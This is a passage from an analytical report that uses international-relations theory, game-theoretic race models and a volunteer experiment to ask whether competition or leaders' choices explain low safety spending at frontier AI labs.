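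Other labs seem to have noticed. On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration reportedly cleared a broad launch about two weeks later. Conner is certain that OpenAI had the treatment of Anthropic in mind.

So the labs don't live under anarchy in the plain sense. A great power would ignore a letter telling it to switch off its best weapon. But the government's authority over the labs undermines the structural explanation of low safety spending only if the government assures a lab that slows down, or spends more on safety, that its rivals must do the same.

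The interventions of 2026 gave no such assurance. They concerned who could use finished models, and Chatham House points out that restricting access just before release doesn't slow development. The export-control order applied to only one company, and Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to treat models with similar cyber capabilities the same way.

No one could predict the next rule either. Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the administration had still not published its framework by mid-October. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official told CNBC in July that the White House doesn't approve companies' releases, but it also describes officials deciding who would get early access. A lab that wanted to triple its safety budget could not count on this government to make its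 competitors do the same, so the labs were still close to anarchy on safety spending.

A classical realist can reply that the labs have some say in this, because they can lobby an existing government for or against rules, while states have no world government to lobby. Days before the export-control order, Amodei had argued that the government should have the power to block models that independent testers find too dangerous, provided there were protections against political favouritism. Weeks earlier, other people in the industry had apparently telephoned the president to get a weaker order. The neorealist may say that companies lobby for whatever rules suit their competitive position, and some surely do. Still, the lack of a binding rule for labs is much easier to change than the lack of a world government for states.

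### How much a lab has to lose

Waltz assumes that states want above all to survive, and some AI labs cannot take survival for granted. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026) and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion the quarter before (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026). It therefore spent about two dollars for every dollar of revenue, and it needs investors to supply the difference. Google DeepMind, by contrast, belongs to Alphabet, whose advertising business can pay for DeepMind's research for as long as Alphabet's managers wish.

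The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric have modelled how this difference affects safety, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* applies their model to AI. A company can fail because it earns too little or because an accident ruins it. Suppose that adding $100 million to a start-up's safety budget raises its chance of running out of money by one percentage point and lowers its chance of a ruinous accident by a fifth of a point. An owner who wants the company to survive won't spend the money. For a lab with a rich parent company, the same spending would make it slightly safer and add little risk of running out of money.

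In the model, companies that mainly fear running out of money take less care than is best for society, and even less than one would expect from companies that simply can't pay for all the damage they might do. Companies that mainly fear accidents can take more care than is best. According to the article, most AI start-ups fear falling behind more than a rare catastrophe, because a start-up that stops growing loses its backers and has to close or sell itself to owners who will push harder. That would be the kind of selection Waltz described, working through investors.

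Anthropic has moved from one side of this comparison towards the other. In 2025, according to the same article, a sudden $20 billion liability could plausibly have bankrupted the AI start-ups, with Anthropic a possible exception because it might have been able to raise more money. By October 2026 Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and had taken in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus for its planned public share sale. But it had also committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power, so its finances were less comfortable than they would seem from its cash alone.

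Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company won't pace the frontier on its own. The company also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it "closed the loop", which means getting AI to improve AI. Since Anthropic has $131 billion, losing seems more likely to mean falling to second or third place than going out of business. Mearsheimer's great powers would see both outcomes as unsafe, since they think only the strongest are safe. A classical realist would suspect that the company wants to stay ahead out of ambition.

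*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This wording should be read with some caution, because companies have legal reasons to list in a prospectus everything that might go wrong.

Investors also have limited direct power at some labs. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders will largely keep control through a special class of shares. Shareholders who dislike a bigger safety budget couldn't easily remove them. Those shareholders could refuse to buy more shares, which would matter to a company with $800 billion of commitments, but this would take longer to have an effect than a vote to dismiss the chief executive.

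If fear for survival explains low safety spending, the labs that burn the most cash should spend the smallest share of their budgets on safety, and labs owned by profitable companies should spend the largest. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives one reason to doubt that this fear is the main cause. It asks whether Altman or Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep an extra $20 billion in cash, and guesses that they wouldn't. That guess seems right only if something besides money, such as the wish to come first, drives imitative and cautious founders alike.

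### Rivalry between companies and rivalry between countries

Politicians and lobbyists often justify developing AI quickly by pointing to China. Waltz's theory fits the contest between the United States and China much better than the one between companies, because no authority stands above the two countries. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, calls the AI world bipolar. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's computing power in large clusters of AI chips, and China had 15%.

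Rivalry with China cannot by itself explain why an American lab spends little on safety. Suppose Washington required every American lab to put 15% of its compute into safety. The labs might all lose ground to China, but none would lose ground to another American lab. Rivalry with China may therefore explain why the government doesn't impose such a rule. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) recounts that Trump gave this reason for the delay in May, saying he didn't want to threaten America's lead. Anarchy between states can thus help keep companies in something close to anarchy. Segal thinks the Communist Party clearly commands China's technology firms, so the government there could presumably impose a rule more easily if it wanted one.

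How much pressure China puts on the United States is disputed. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that a race needs a finish line and that this one has none, because discoveries spread to competitors. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that used the same approach. If each advance shows competitors what is possible, moving faster also speeds them up.

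Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, argues instead that AI is "first-past-the-post" for the two superpowers, because the best models and the most computing power will help decide who dominates the world. Yet he also finds that freely available models keep catching up with the frontier within months. Both can be true only if a lead of a few months is enough to win something lasting. Self-improving AI might make such a lead enough, if the improvements compound faster than others can copy them. Arbel and Tokson doubt this will happen because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity.

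They also suggest that talk of an arms race can lower safety by putting real pressure on labs or by giving "a convenient alibi to labs that deprioritize safety". A neorealist would stress the pressure and a classical realist the alibi. Executives' statements about China can't settle which explanation is right, because executives would say the same thing in either case.

### Five tests

Predicting what AI companies will do from either account requires stating it more strongly than its proponents did. Waltz declined to predict what individual states would do, so this report takes the neorealist account to be the stronger claim that competition leaves a lab no alternative to underinvesting in safety. Krasner complained that classical realists can explain nearly anything after the fact. A fair test of their account therefore requires a researcher to write down each leader's priorities, based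 on earlier speeches and decisions, before looking at the lab's budget.

| Outcome | If competition leaves no alternative | If leaders choose |
|---|---|---|
| General level of safety shares | Low at every lab in close competition | No fixed level, and high where a leader puts safety first |
| Spread among similarly placed labs | Narrow, and narrowing over time | Wide, in line with leaders' priorities |
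| After a change of leader | Soon back to the old level | A lasting move towards the new leader's priorities |
| After a change in rivalry | Every lab cuts when rivalry tightens and spends more when it eases | Labs react differently, or not at all |
| Costly restraint by one lab | Rare, and soon reversed or punished | Occasional, and able to last |

The overall share of research compute that labs put into safety is the weakest of these tests, since a low share is consistent with both accounts. It would count against neorealism if closely matched labs all put a third of their research compute into safety without a rule requiring it, and against classical realism if the share stayed at a few per cent everywhere for years, even at labs whose founders set them up to make AI safe.

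Even without a race, labs could spend a small share of their budgets on safety because other people bear part of the harm from accidents. A lab that pays for a safety discovery also can't easily stop others from using it, so each lab has a reason to let someone else pay. It therefore helps to look at which kinds of safety work labs fund. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that competition rewards work on faults that customers notice, such as invented facts, and discourages work on rare catastrophes. A leader who worried about catastrophe and was free to choose would fund both.

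Suppose three similarly placed labs devote 5%, 6% and 7% of their research compute to safety. A neorealist would expect roughly this spread, but would struggle to explain shares of 3%, 6% and 20% if they lasted several years and the lab at 20% kept its customers. A classical realist would struggle to explain nearly identical shares at labs whose leaders had disagreed in public for years about how dangerous AI is.

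Few labs are similarly placed. OpenAI and Anthropic are perhaps the closest pair, but their finances differ greatly, and so have their customers. Landymore writes that Anthropic has cornered the corporate market with its coding tools while OpenAI has concentrated more on consumers, though OpenAI now gets most of its revenue from businesses. A lab that sells to businesses may do more safety work because its customers will pay for it, whatever its leader believes.

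Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Waltz might call this socialisation, but companies can copy one another's policies without copying their spending, so one should also compare their safety budgets rather than their documents.

A change of leader at a lab comes closest to the replacement test. If a new chief executive doubled the share of resources going to safety and it stayed doubled for years, with the same competitors, funding and laws, the neorealist account would be wrong about that lab. The classical realist account would be wrong about it if several leaders with opposite convictions came and went and the share never changed.

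However, boards usually replace leaders when a company is in trouble or about to change course, and either could alter the safety budget by itself. A successor may also share the old leader's beliefs, as Chamberlain's successor probably would have in 1938. And where founders keep control, as at Anthropic, there may be no change of leader to study.

A neorealist expects labs to respond in the same direction when rivalry changes. If a lab gained a long lead and used all of it to go faster rather than spend more on safety, that would count against neorealism. Classical realism would be in doubt if every lab cut the share of its resources it spends on safety by about the same amount each time a strong competitor appeared, regardless of who was in charge. Timing may also help to separate the effects of competition for customers from those of rivalry between the United States and China. If labs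 cut safety work after an American competitor's release but not after an equally impressive Chinese one, competition for customers is the more likely cause.

Events that change how much competition AI companies face usually change other things too. The shutdown of Fable 5 weakened Anthropic for nineteen days, which should have eased the pressure on OpenAI. But every lab also learned from it that a flaw in its safeguards could lead to the loss of its best model. If OpenAI had spent more on safety that summer, either the reduced pressure or the awareness of that risk could have been the reason.

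Restraint by a single developer is evidence only if the developer gives something up. A lab that delays a model because it lacks the chips to run it has sacrificed nothing. Waltz would expect a lab that makes a real sacrifice to hold back to lose ground. It would count against his account if a lab held back for a year or more while its rivals pressed on, and still kept its position. It would weaken the classical realist account if no lab ever tried to hold back, although several had the money and leaders who said it would be right, or if every attempt collapsed within months.

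Restraint can also be someone else's decision. Altman announced the limited release of GPT-5.6 in June as "bad news" and said that the government had asked for it, though from the outside it looked like the company's own caution.

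## Formal models of the trade-off between speed and safety

In a mathematical model of the race, one can easily change the parameter for how much a leader minds a catastrophe, keep the rivals the same, and solve the model again. Nobody can rerun the past few years with a different chief executive at OpenAI and the same rivals. Economists have built such models mainly to find out how dangerous a race would be, but the models are just as useful for studying what drives it.

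All of these models are games in the economist's sense. Each specifies the developers, the choices open to them, and the payoff each developer receives from every combination of choices. The number of developers and their resources are part of the structure. Payoffs are only partly structural, because they depend both on the size of the market, which no leader sets, and on how a leader weighs winning against disaster.

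### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model's assumptions. Each team gets a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing. Each team can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety a little, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs.

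How far teams cut safety depends partly on their enmity, or e. A team with an enmity of 0 is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the stronger leads by 0.2. If the stronger team chooses safety s, the weaker one can overtake it only by being at least 0.2 less safe. Overtaking would give the weaker team a payoff of about s − 0.2, while staying behind gives it s(1 − e). It stays behind as long as e × s is no more than 0.2, so the stronger team can keep its lead at any safety level up to 0.2/e. If e is 1, the highest such level is 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If e is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 60%, and if e is 0.2, the stronger team can be perfectly safe and still win.

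The number of teams and their capabilities are the same in all three cases. Enmity is an attitude, and in this example the trailing team's enmity is what matters. Replacing the stronger team's leader with someone equally keen to win would change nothing, but a less hostile leader of the weaker team could prevent the disaster. So replacing one lab's leader may reveal little about that lab's safety, because the choice that matters is a rival's.

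Armstrong and his co-authors also found that adding teams can increase the danger and, more surprisingly, that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows it is barely ahead has a strong reason to take fewer safety precautions.

### Racing at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI brings "doom" but delays the AGI. If the same total resources are split among more firms, more of the total goes to speed, and doom becomes more likely once a firm reaches AGI.

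The paper also identifies a critical number of firms, above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm. Firms still race when there are more of them than this. In an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a firm that dropped out would still be exposed to a catastrophe caused by another firm's mistakes, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

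Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the same critical number of firms. In a market with few firms, they can make AGI safer because each firm can do more safety work alongside its research. Above the critical number, they make doom more likely. A government that restricts chips might therefore reduce safety in a small market.

The finding that companies race even at a loss is perhaps the best theoretical support for the view that competition leaves no alternative. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result, which it calls the "suicide region", and concludes that racing is the only rational strategy. But it also finds that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe releases, even when the worst outcome is extinction. It argues that the same failure of control could cause a survivable accident or a fatal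 one, so a company that guards against lawsuits over survivable accidents also makes fatal ones less likely. This answers part of the usual objection that nobody can sue after a catastrophe. Liability is still a structural remedy, because it changes the rules for every leader.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give leaders' choices a larger role. If one firm can credibly commit to slowing down and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Such a commitment is hard to make credible. A chief executive can quickly announce a bigger safety budget, but rivals will wonder whether the firm would keep it after a competitor's next successful product launch.

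### A worked example

A smaller model, made for this report as an illustration, makes it easier to see which assumptions matter. Its own assumptions were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

Each of n firms puts a share x of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. A firm wins with probability equal to its own x divided by the sum of all the firms' x. For example, if two firms choose 0.3 and 0.1, the faster one wins three times in four. The winner causes a disaster with probability equal to its own x. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others. A disaster destroys the prize and makes every firm lose d, so d measures how bad a disaster is relative to the value of winning.

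Let X be the sum of all the shares and Q the sum of their squares. A firm wins safely with probability (x/X)(1 − x), and some firm or other causes a disaster with probability Q/X. The firm's expected payoff is therefore

[x(1 − x) − dQ] / X.

If the firm raises x slightly, the top of this fraction changes at the rate 1 − 2x(1 + d) and the bottom at the rate 1. A fraction whose bottom grows at the rate 1 peaks where the rate of change of the top equals the fraction itself:

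1 − 2x(1 + d) = [x(1 − x) − dQ] / X.

In a symmetric equilibrium every firm chooses the same x, so X = nx and Q = nx². Substituting these and multiplying both sides by n gives n − 2nx(1 + d) = 1 − x − dnx. Collecting the terms in x gives

x = (n − 1) / [(n − 1) + n(1 + d)].

Since all the firms choose the same x, it is also the probability of disaster.

| Firms (n) | Cost of disaster (d) | Share put into speed (x) | Expected payoff of each firm |
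|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.29 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

When d is 1, going from two firms to five raises the share put into speed from 0.20 to 0.29. With more firms, each has a smaller chance of winning, so it risks less of its own prize by going faster, and it has more rivals to take winnings from. The effect levels off because, however many firms compete, the share never exceeds 1/(2 + d), which is 0.33 when d is 1.

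The firms race at a loss once there are more than 2 + 1/d of them. At d = 1, three firms break even, and five would all be better off if nobody had raced. Yet none of the five gains by leaving, because the other four would then settle at a share of 0.27, and the firm that left would expect to lose 0.27 instead of 0.14. The cutoff of 2 + 1/d firms resembles the one in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* but is weaker, because here winning itself always has a positive expected value.

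The loss a firm attaches to a disaster (d) matters at least as much as the number of rivals. With two firms, raising d from 0 to 9 cuts the share they put into speed from 0.33 to 0.05. Liability law could raise d for every firm, but d also depends on how much a firm's leader cares about people outside the firm.

A neorealist could fairly object that this comparison changes both leaders. Suppose instead that only one of two firms gets a leader with d = 9, while the other keeps a leader with d = 0. Each firm's best choice then follows from the same condition, using its own d and its rival's actual share. Both conditions hold when the careful firm chooses about 0.13 and the careless one about 0.25.

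Giving one firm a careful leader cuts that firm's share from 0.33 to 0.13. Its rival also slows, from 0.33 to 0.25, because it can now win without going so fast. The chance of disaster falls from 33% to 21%. Two careful leaders would bring it down to 5%, more than twice the reduction.

The careful leader also goes much faster against a careless rival (0.13) than against another careful one (0.05), partly because its victory keeps the careless firm from winning. A founder who fears AI could use this reasoning to justify entering the race, and in the model the reasoning would be correct.

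If the rival puts everything into speed, the values of the other firm's leader no longer affect that firm's best choice. The rival is then certain to cause a disaster if it wins, so the other firm can get the prize or avoid a disaster only by winning safely itself. It therefore does best to maximise the chance of a safe win, whatever the value of d, and the best share to put into speed is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Structure determines the firm's choice here, but only because the rival's leader chose to be reckless.

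The sizes of these shares mean little, because even the careless firms in the illustration spend two-thirds of their resources on safety, far more than real developers do. The directions of the effects are more informative, but they also depend on the model's assumptions. In particular, firms cannot respond to what their rivals do, and a firm that makes even slight progress while the others make none is almost certain to win.

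### How much of the speed comes from the contest

Gan tries to quantify each pressure to race. His model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical labs each choose how much of their compute to devote to capability research. At full speed, they devote half their compute to it, the period lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. He takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

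A lab that slows down gains time for safety research. Gan therefore asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab accepts it, and calls this the lab's hurdle. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, so a hurdle of 1% means that a month of delay must lower the hazard by 0.01. At full speed the hurdle is 8.3% a month, and it has three parts:

- Discounting adds 0.25%, because money that arrives later is worth less.
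- Harm to the other labs adds 0.50%. Each lab counts only its own third of the danger it adds, so it asks for a reduction three times as large to make up for the same delay.
- The contest for commercial leadership adds 7.5%. Each month of head start raises a lab's odds against a rival by about 8%, and there are two rivals to beat.

If a rule set the same research share for all three labs, discounting would be their only remaining reason to hurry, since no lab gains a lead when they all slow down together. The hurdle would fall to 0.25%, and the labs would take 69 months instead of 18.

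| Pressures included | Compute used for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 50% | 75% |
| Discounting and the contest | 3.1% | 33% |
| Discounting and harm to other labs | 0.33% | 12% |
| Discounting only | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between the race and the common rule. If labs first count the harm they do to one another, removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the gap. The average across the two orders is about 65%. The order matters because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger weighs every private gain from speed, including the gain from beating its rivals, three times as heavily relative to the danger as a lab that counts all of it.

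The 7.5% figure rests on an assumption rather than a measurement. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The contest part is therefore what remains after discounting and harm to the other labs. If the real reason for the speed were a leader's ambition or overconfidence, the contest part would still include its effect.

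The remainder depends heavily on beliefs about danger. When Gan sets the probability of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, the hurdle needed to explain the same race drops to 1.7%, and the contest has to account for only about 1% a month. Below roughly 12%, the contest doesn't have to account for any of it, because discounting and the neglected harm to other labs would be enough to push research past half of compute. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates run from 5% to 10%, though these don't assume a full-speed takeoff. A leader who shared the researchers' optimism might race without caring much about being first.

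The number of labs also has a large effect. As it rises from two to three to four, the hurdle rises from 5.0% to 8.3% to 10.6%, and the research share rises from 11% to 50% to 95%, the most the model allows. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues split a fixed pool of resources among more firms, whereas Gan gives each new lab its own compute. The effect of crowding is more believable because it has the same direction under such different assumptions. If each additional lab also adds its own danger, each lab's research share can fall as more join, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

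In Gan's model, if only one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research from 50% to 35% of compute, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. This decrease is 27% of the reduction a common rule would bring.

His model does little to explain why safety shares are low, because it fixes the safety share at 5% of compute and lets labs choose only their speed. If that share were fixed at 25% instead, racing labs would speed up, taking compute from customers to raise capability research to 75% of the total, and the probability of catastrophe would still be 54%. With the same share and a common rule on speed, the probability would be about 4%.

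### When rivals can respond

In Gan's model, labs choose a speed once and keep to it, but real labs watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than a firm at full speed. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk can grow as the firm gets further ahead of safety knowledge.

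Whether the firms race depends on how large this risk is. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, and find two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing by evenly matched firms is not.
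- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium, and racing whatever happens is not.

If both firms race instead of pacing, each gains from its own extra progress and loses from its rival's, for a net gain of (1 − g)(α − β). When the danger exceeds this gain, both are better off pacing. But a firm that slows down while its rival races regardless gives up the full benefit of its own extra progress, (1 − g)α, and is still hurt by its rival's. A firm therefore benefits from slowing down alone only when the danger is even higher.

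In the paper's example, α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.0, and the effective hazard is 0.9. A firm with a small lead considers slowing until its rival catches up and then racing again. Against a rival that always races, this is worth 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 from racing at once, so the firm races. If the rival would slow down too, both firms would do better by slowing. The firms, their profits and the danger are the same in both cases, which differ only in what each firm expects the other to do.

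This structure leaves the outcome open, but no single leader can settle it. It also confirms part of the neorealist claim, since pacing doesn't last when the danger is low. Faster safety progress and greater patience both make pacing easier to sustain. Investors may push a lab to be impatient, but leaders also differ in how patient they are.

Secrecy makes pacing harder because labs use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a lab could break an agreement long before anyone noticed. If detection takes six months and safety advances at half of full speed, a lab that cheats gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. In the middle range of danger, pacing collapses once the detection delay exceeds a certain length. The paper suggests placing outside evaluators, such as staff of the testing organisation METR, inside the labs to report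 on unreleased models.

A lab may also doubt that its rival would ever stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms for whom stopping is permanent and removes any further danger. Each firm may be rational or a "crazy" type that never stops, and neither knows which the other is. The outcome depends on the level of trust between them. When trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes. When it is intermediate, rational firms may all stop immediately or all race forever. When it is high, a rational firm is willing to stop first, and two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

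A little trust in a rival can be enough for a leader to stop racing. In one of the paper's numerical examples, disaster strikes after one unit of time on average if the race continues, and news that a rival has stopped takes two units to arrive. The formulas then put the boundaries at about a 9% and a 17% chance that the rival is rational. They are low because continuing the race is close to suicidal in this example. A leader who thought the danger smaller would need more trust.

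Better monitoring doesn't always help in this model. If firms plan to stop on the same day, each is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other stopped, and faster news strengthens this temptation. With about an 8% chance that the rival is rational, speeding up the news initially destroys the equilibrium in which both stop. Stopping before the rival becomes worthwhile only when news travels about four times faster than the speed at which that equilibrium disappears. An agreement to make labs more transparent could therefore do harm if it sped up the news only partway to that point.

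### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who say that a lab has no choice often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats this description as central to the case for racing and rejects it. The paper argues, among other things, that racing makes opponents more likely to race, whereas the prisoner's dilemma takes the opponent's choice as given.

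The main alternative is the trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt after Rousseau's story of the hunters. Each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and races only if it expects the other to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria.

The blog post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* shows how one game turns into the other. Two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. The winner's AI escapes control with probability p, which is a disaster for both. If winning is worth 1, losing to the rival −1, disaster −9 and mutual restraint 0, a side that builds alone has an expected payoff of (1 − p) − 9p. Building alone is therefore better than mutual restraint only when p is below 10%.

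| Probability of disaster | Your choice | Your payoff if the rival pauses | Your payoff if the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Pause | 0 | −1.40 |
| 5% | Build | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| 20% | Pause | 0 | −2.60 |
| 20% | Build | −1.00 | −1.80 |

At a 5% risk of disaster, building is better whether or not the rival builds, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, building is better only if the rival builds, so the game is a trust dilemma. The risk at which the game changes depends on how bad disaster is relative to how good winning is. If disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good, a 1% risk is enough to make mutual restraint an equilibrium. If disaster is only as bad as winning is good, the risk has to reach 50%.

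This argument is correct on its assumptions, but an agreement can be possible and still fragile. At a 20% risk, pausing is the better choice only if you think the rival is at least 44% likely to pause. At 11%, just above the crossover, you would have to be about 90% sure. If losing the race were as bad as a disaster, the trust needed at a 20% risk would rise from 44% to 80%, although the crossover would stay at 10%. Warnings about how terrible it would be to lose therefore make a pause harder to reach, but they don't turn the race into a prisoner's dilemma.

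The ratio of 9 to 1 is also a guess about what leaders want. One reader of the post objected that a leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. Such a leader would value winning very highly and could face a prisoner's dilemma, while a more contented rival faced a trust dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. If Hassabis meant his answer, it fits a trust dilemma better, because in a prisoner's dilemma he would have a reason to keep building while the others paused.

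In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the same argument about the United States and China from premises a neorealist would accept. They assume that states care above all about survival and that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. A state close to that advantage would then invite a preemptive attack. The superintelligence could also defeat the state's own army if the state lost control of it, and whoever commanded it could overturn the state's political system. Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed states would prefer mutual restraint to a race and would mainly need a way to verify that restraint. Anarchy and the primacy of survival therefore don't imply that states must race.

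Verification may be harder than they suggest. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verification slows the race during development but adds instability at the end, when one side might break out and finish first and an agreement would matter most.

### What a unique equilibrium leaves open

A model can have only one equilibrium even when structure alone does not determine the result. The worked example has exactly one symmetric equilibrium for any number of firms and any d, but that equilibrium depends on what the leaders are assumed to want and believe. With two firms, the share put into speed can range from 0.33 down to almost zero, depending on how much the leaders mind a disaster.

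Waltz specified what states want in a principled way, by assuming that they all want to survive. The equivalent for a company is a leader who cares only about the company's survival and thinks defeat would destroy it. That leader would consider a rival's victory as bad as a global disaster, which in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model means an enmity of 1 and the lowest safety. A leader who considers a global disaster worse than losing the company has a lower enmity.

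A neorealist can reply that selection works on leaders too. If boards and investors remove leaders who worry about disaster, d is itself a product of structure. None of these models includes boards that can dismiss leaders or investors who can withdraw, so they cannot be used to test this reply.

Where racing and pacing are both equilibria, the number of labs and the size of the prize cannot by themselves explain which one occurs. The explanation also has to include what leaders expect of one another, which depends on their reputations and past conduct. Classical realists emphasise this kind of cause, but it also limits each leader's power. A chief executive who wants to pace has to convince rivals, and one lab's record of broken promises can keep the others racing.

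## Experiments and simulated races

Researchers who build a formal model have to assume what leaders want and how they respond to one another. In experiments and role-playing games, the players decide this themselves. Researchers can also change either the situation or the players while keeping the other the same.

### A race between paid volunteers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports one of the few direct tests, an online experiment that paired strangers and asked each to run a company racing the other's for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose at the same time whether to develop their technology safely or unsafely. A Safe choice moved a company forward one step, and an Unsafe choice moved it one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so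 a race lasted nine rounds on average.

If both players chose Safe in a round, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won another 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

A player who chose Unsafe and then won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap. With a cap of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. A player who came second could not suffer a setback. The researchers varied only the cap, setting it at 10%, 60% or 90%.

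| Cap on the risk of a setback | Expected points each if both always choose Safe | Expected points each if both always choose Unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

Under the 90% cap, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect to earn about an eighth as much as two who always chose Safe, yet people chose Unsafe more than half the time.

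The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. The data supported neither of the two predictions the researchers had registered in advance. The first was that players would choose Safe more often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap. The second was that players' appetite for risk would be linked, in either direction, to how often they chose Unsafe. To measure this appetite, the researchers first had each participant pick one of six coin-flip gambles, which ranged from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. The choice of gamble did not significantly predict behaviour in the race.

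This second result is fairly firm. The paper's estimates imply, with 95% confidence, that the boldest gamblers' odds of choosing Unsafe were between 30% lower and 26% higher than those of the most cautious. That range is compatible with a modest effect but not a large one. However, a single choice among six gambles is a crude measure of attitude to risk.

The researchers added the 10% cap later, and players under it chose Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation. However, 69% of that group was South African, compared with 23% of the group under the 60% cap. The difference is no longer statistically significant in regressions that account for nationality and for the pairing of players.

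The paper's other findings about behaviour are exploratory. The researchers looked for these patterns after seeing that the planned comparisons had failed, so the patterns are more likely to be flukes. In the strongest one, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. For a player who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, that means a 70% chance. People who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to do so later.

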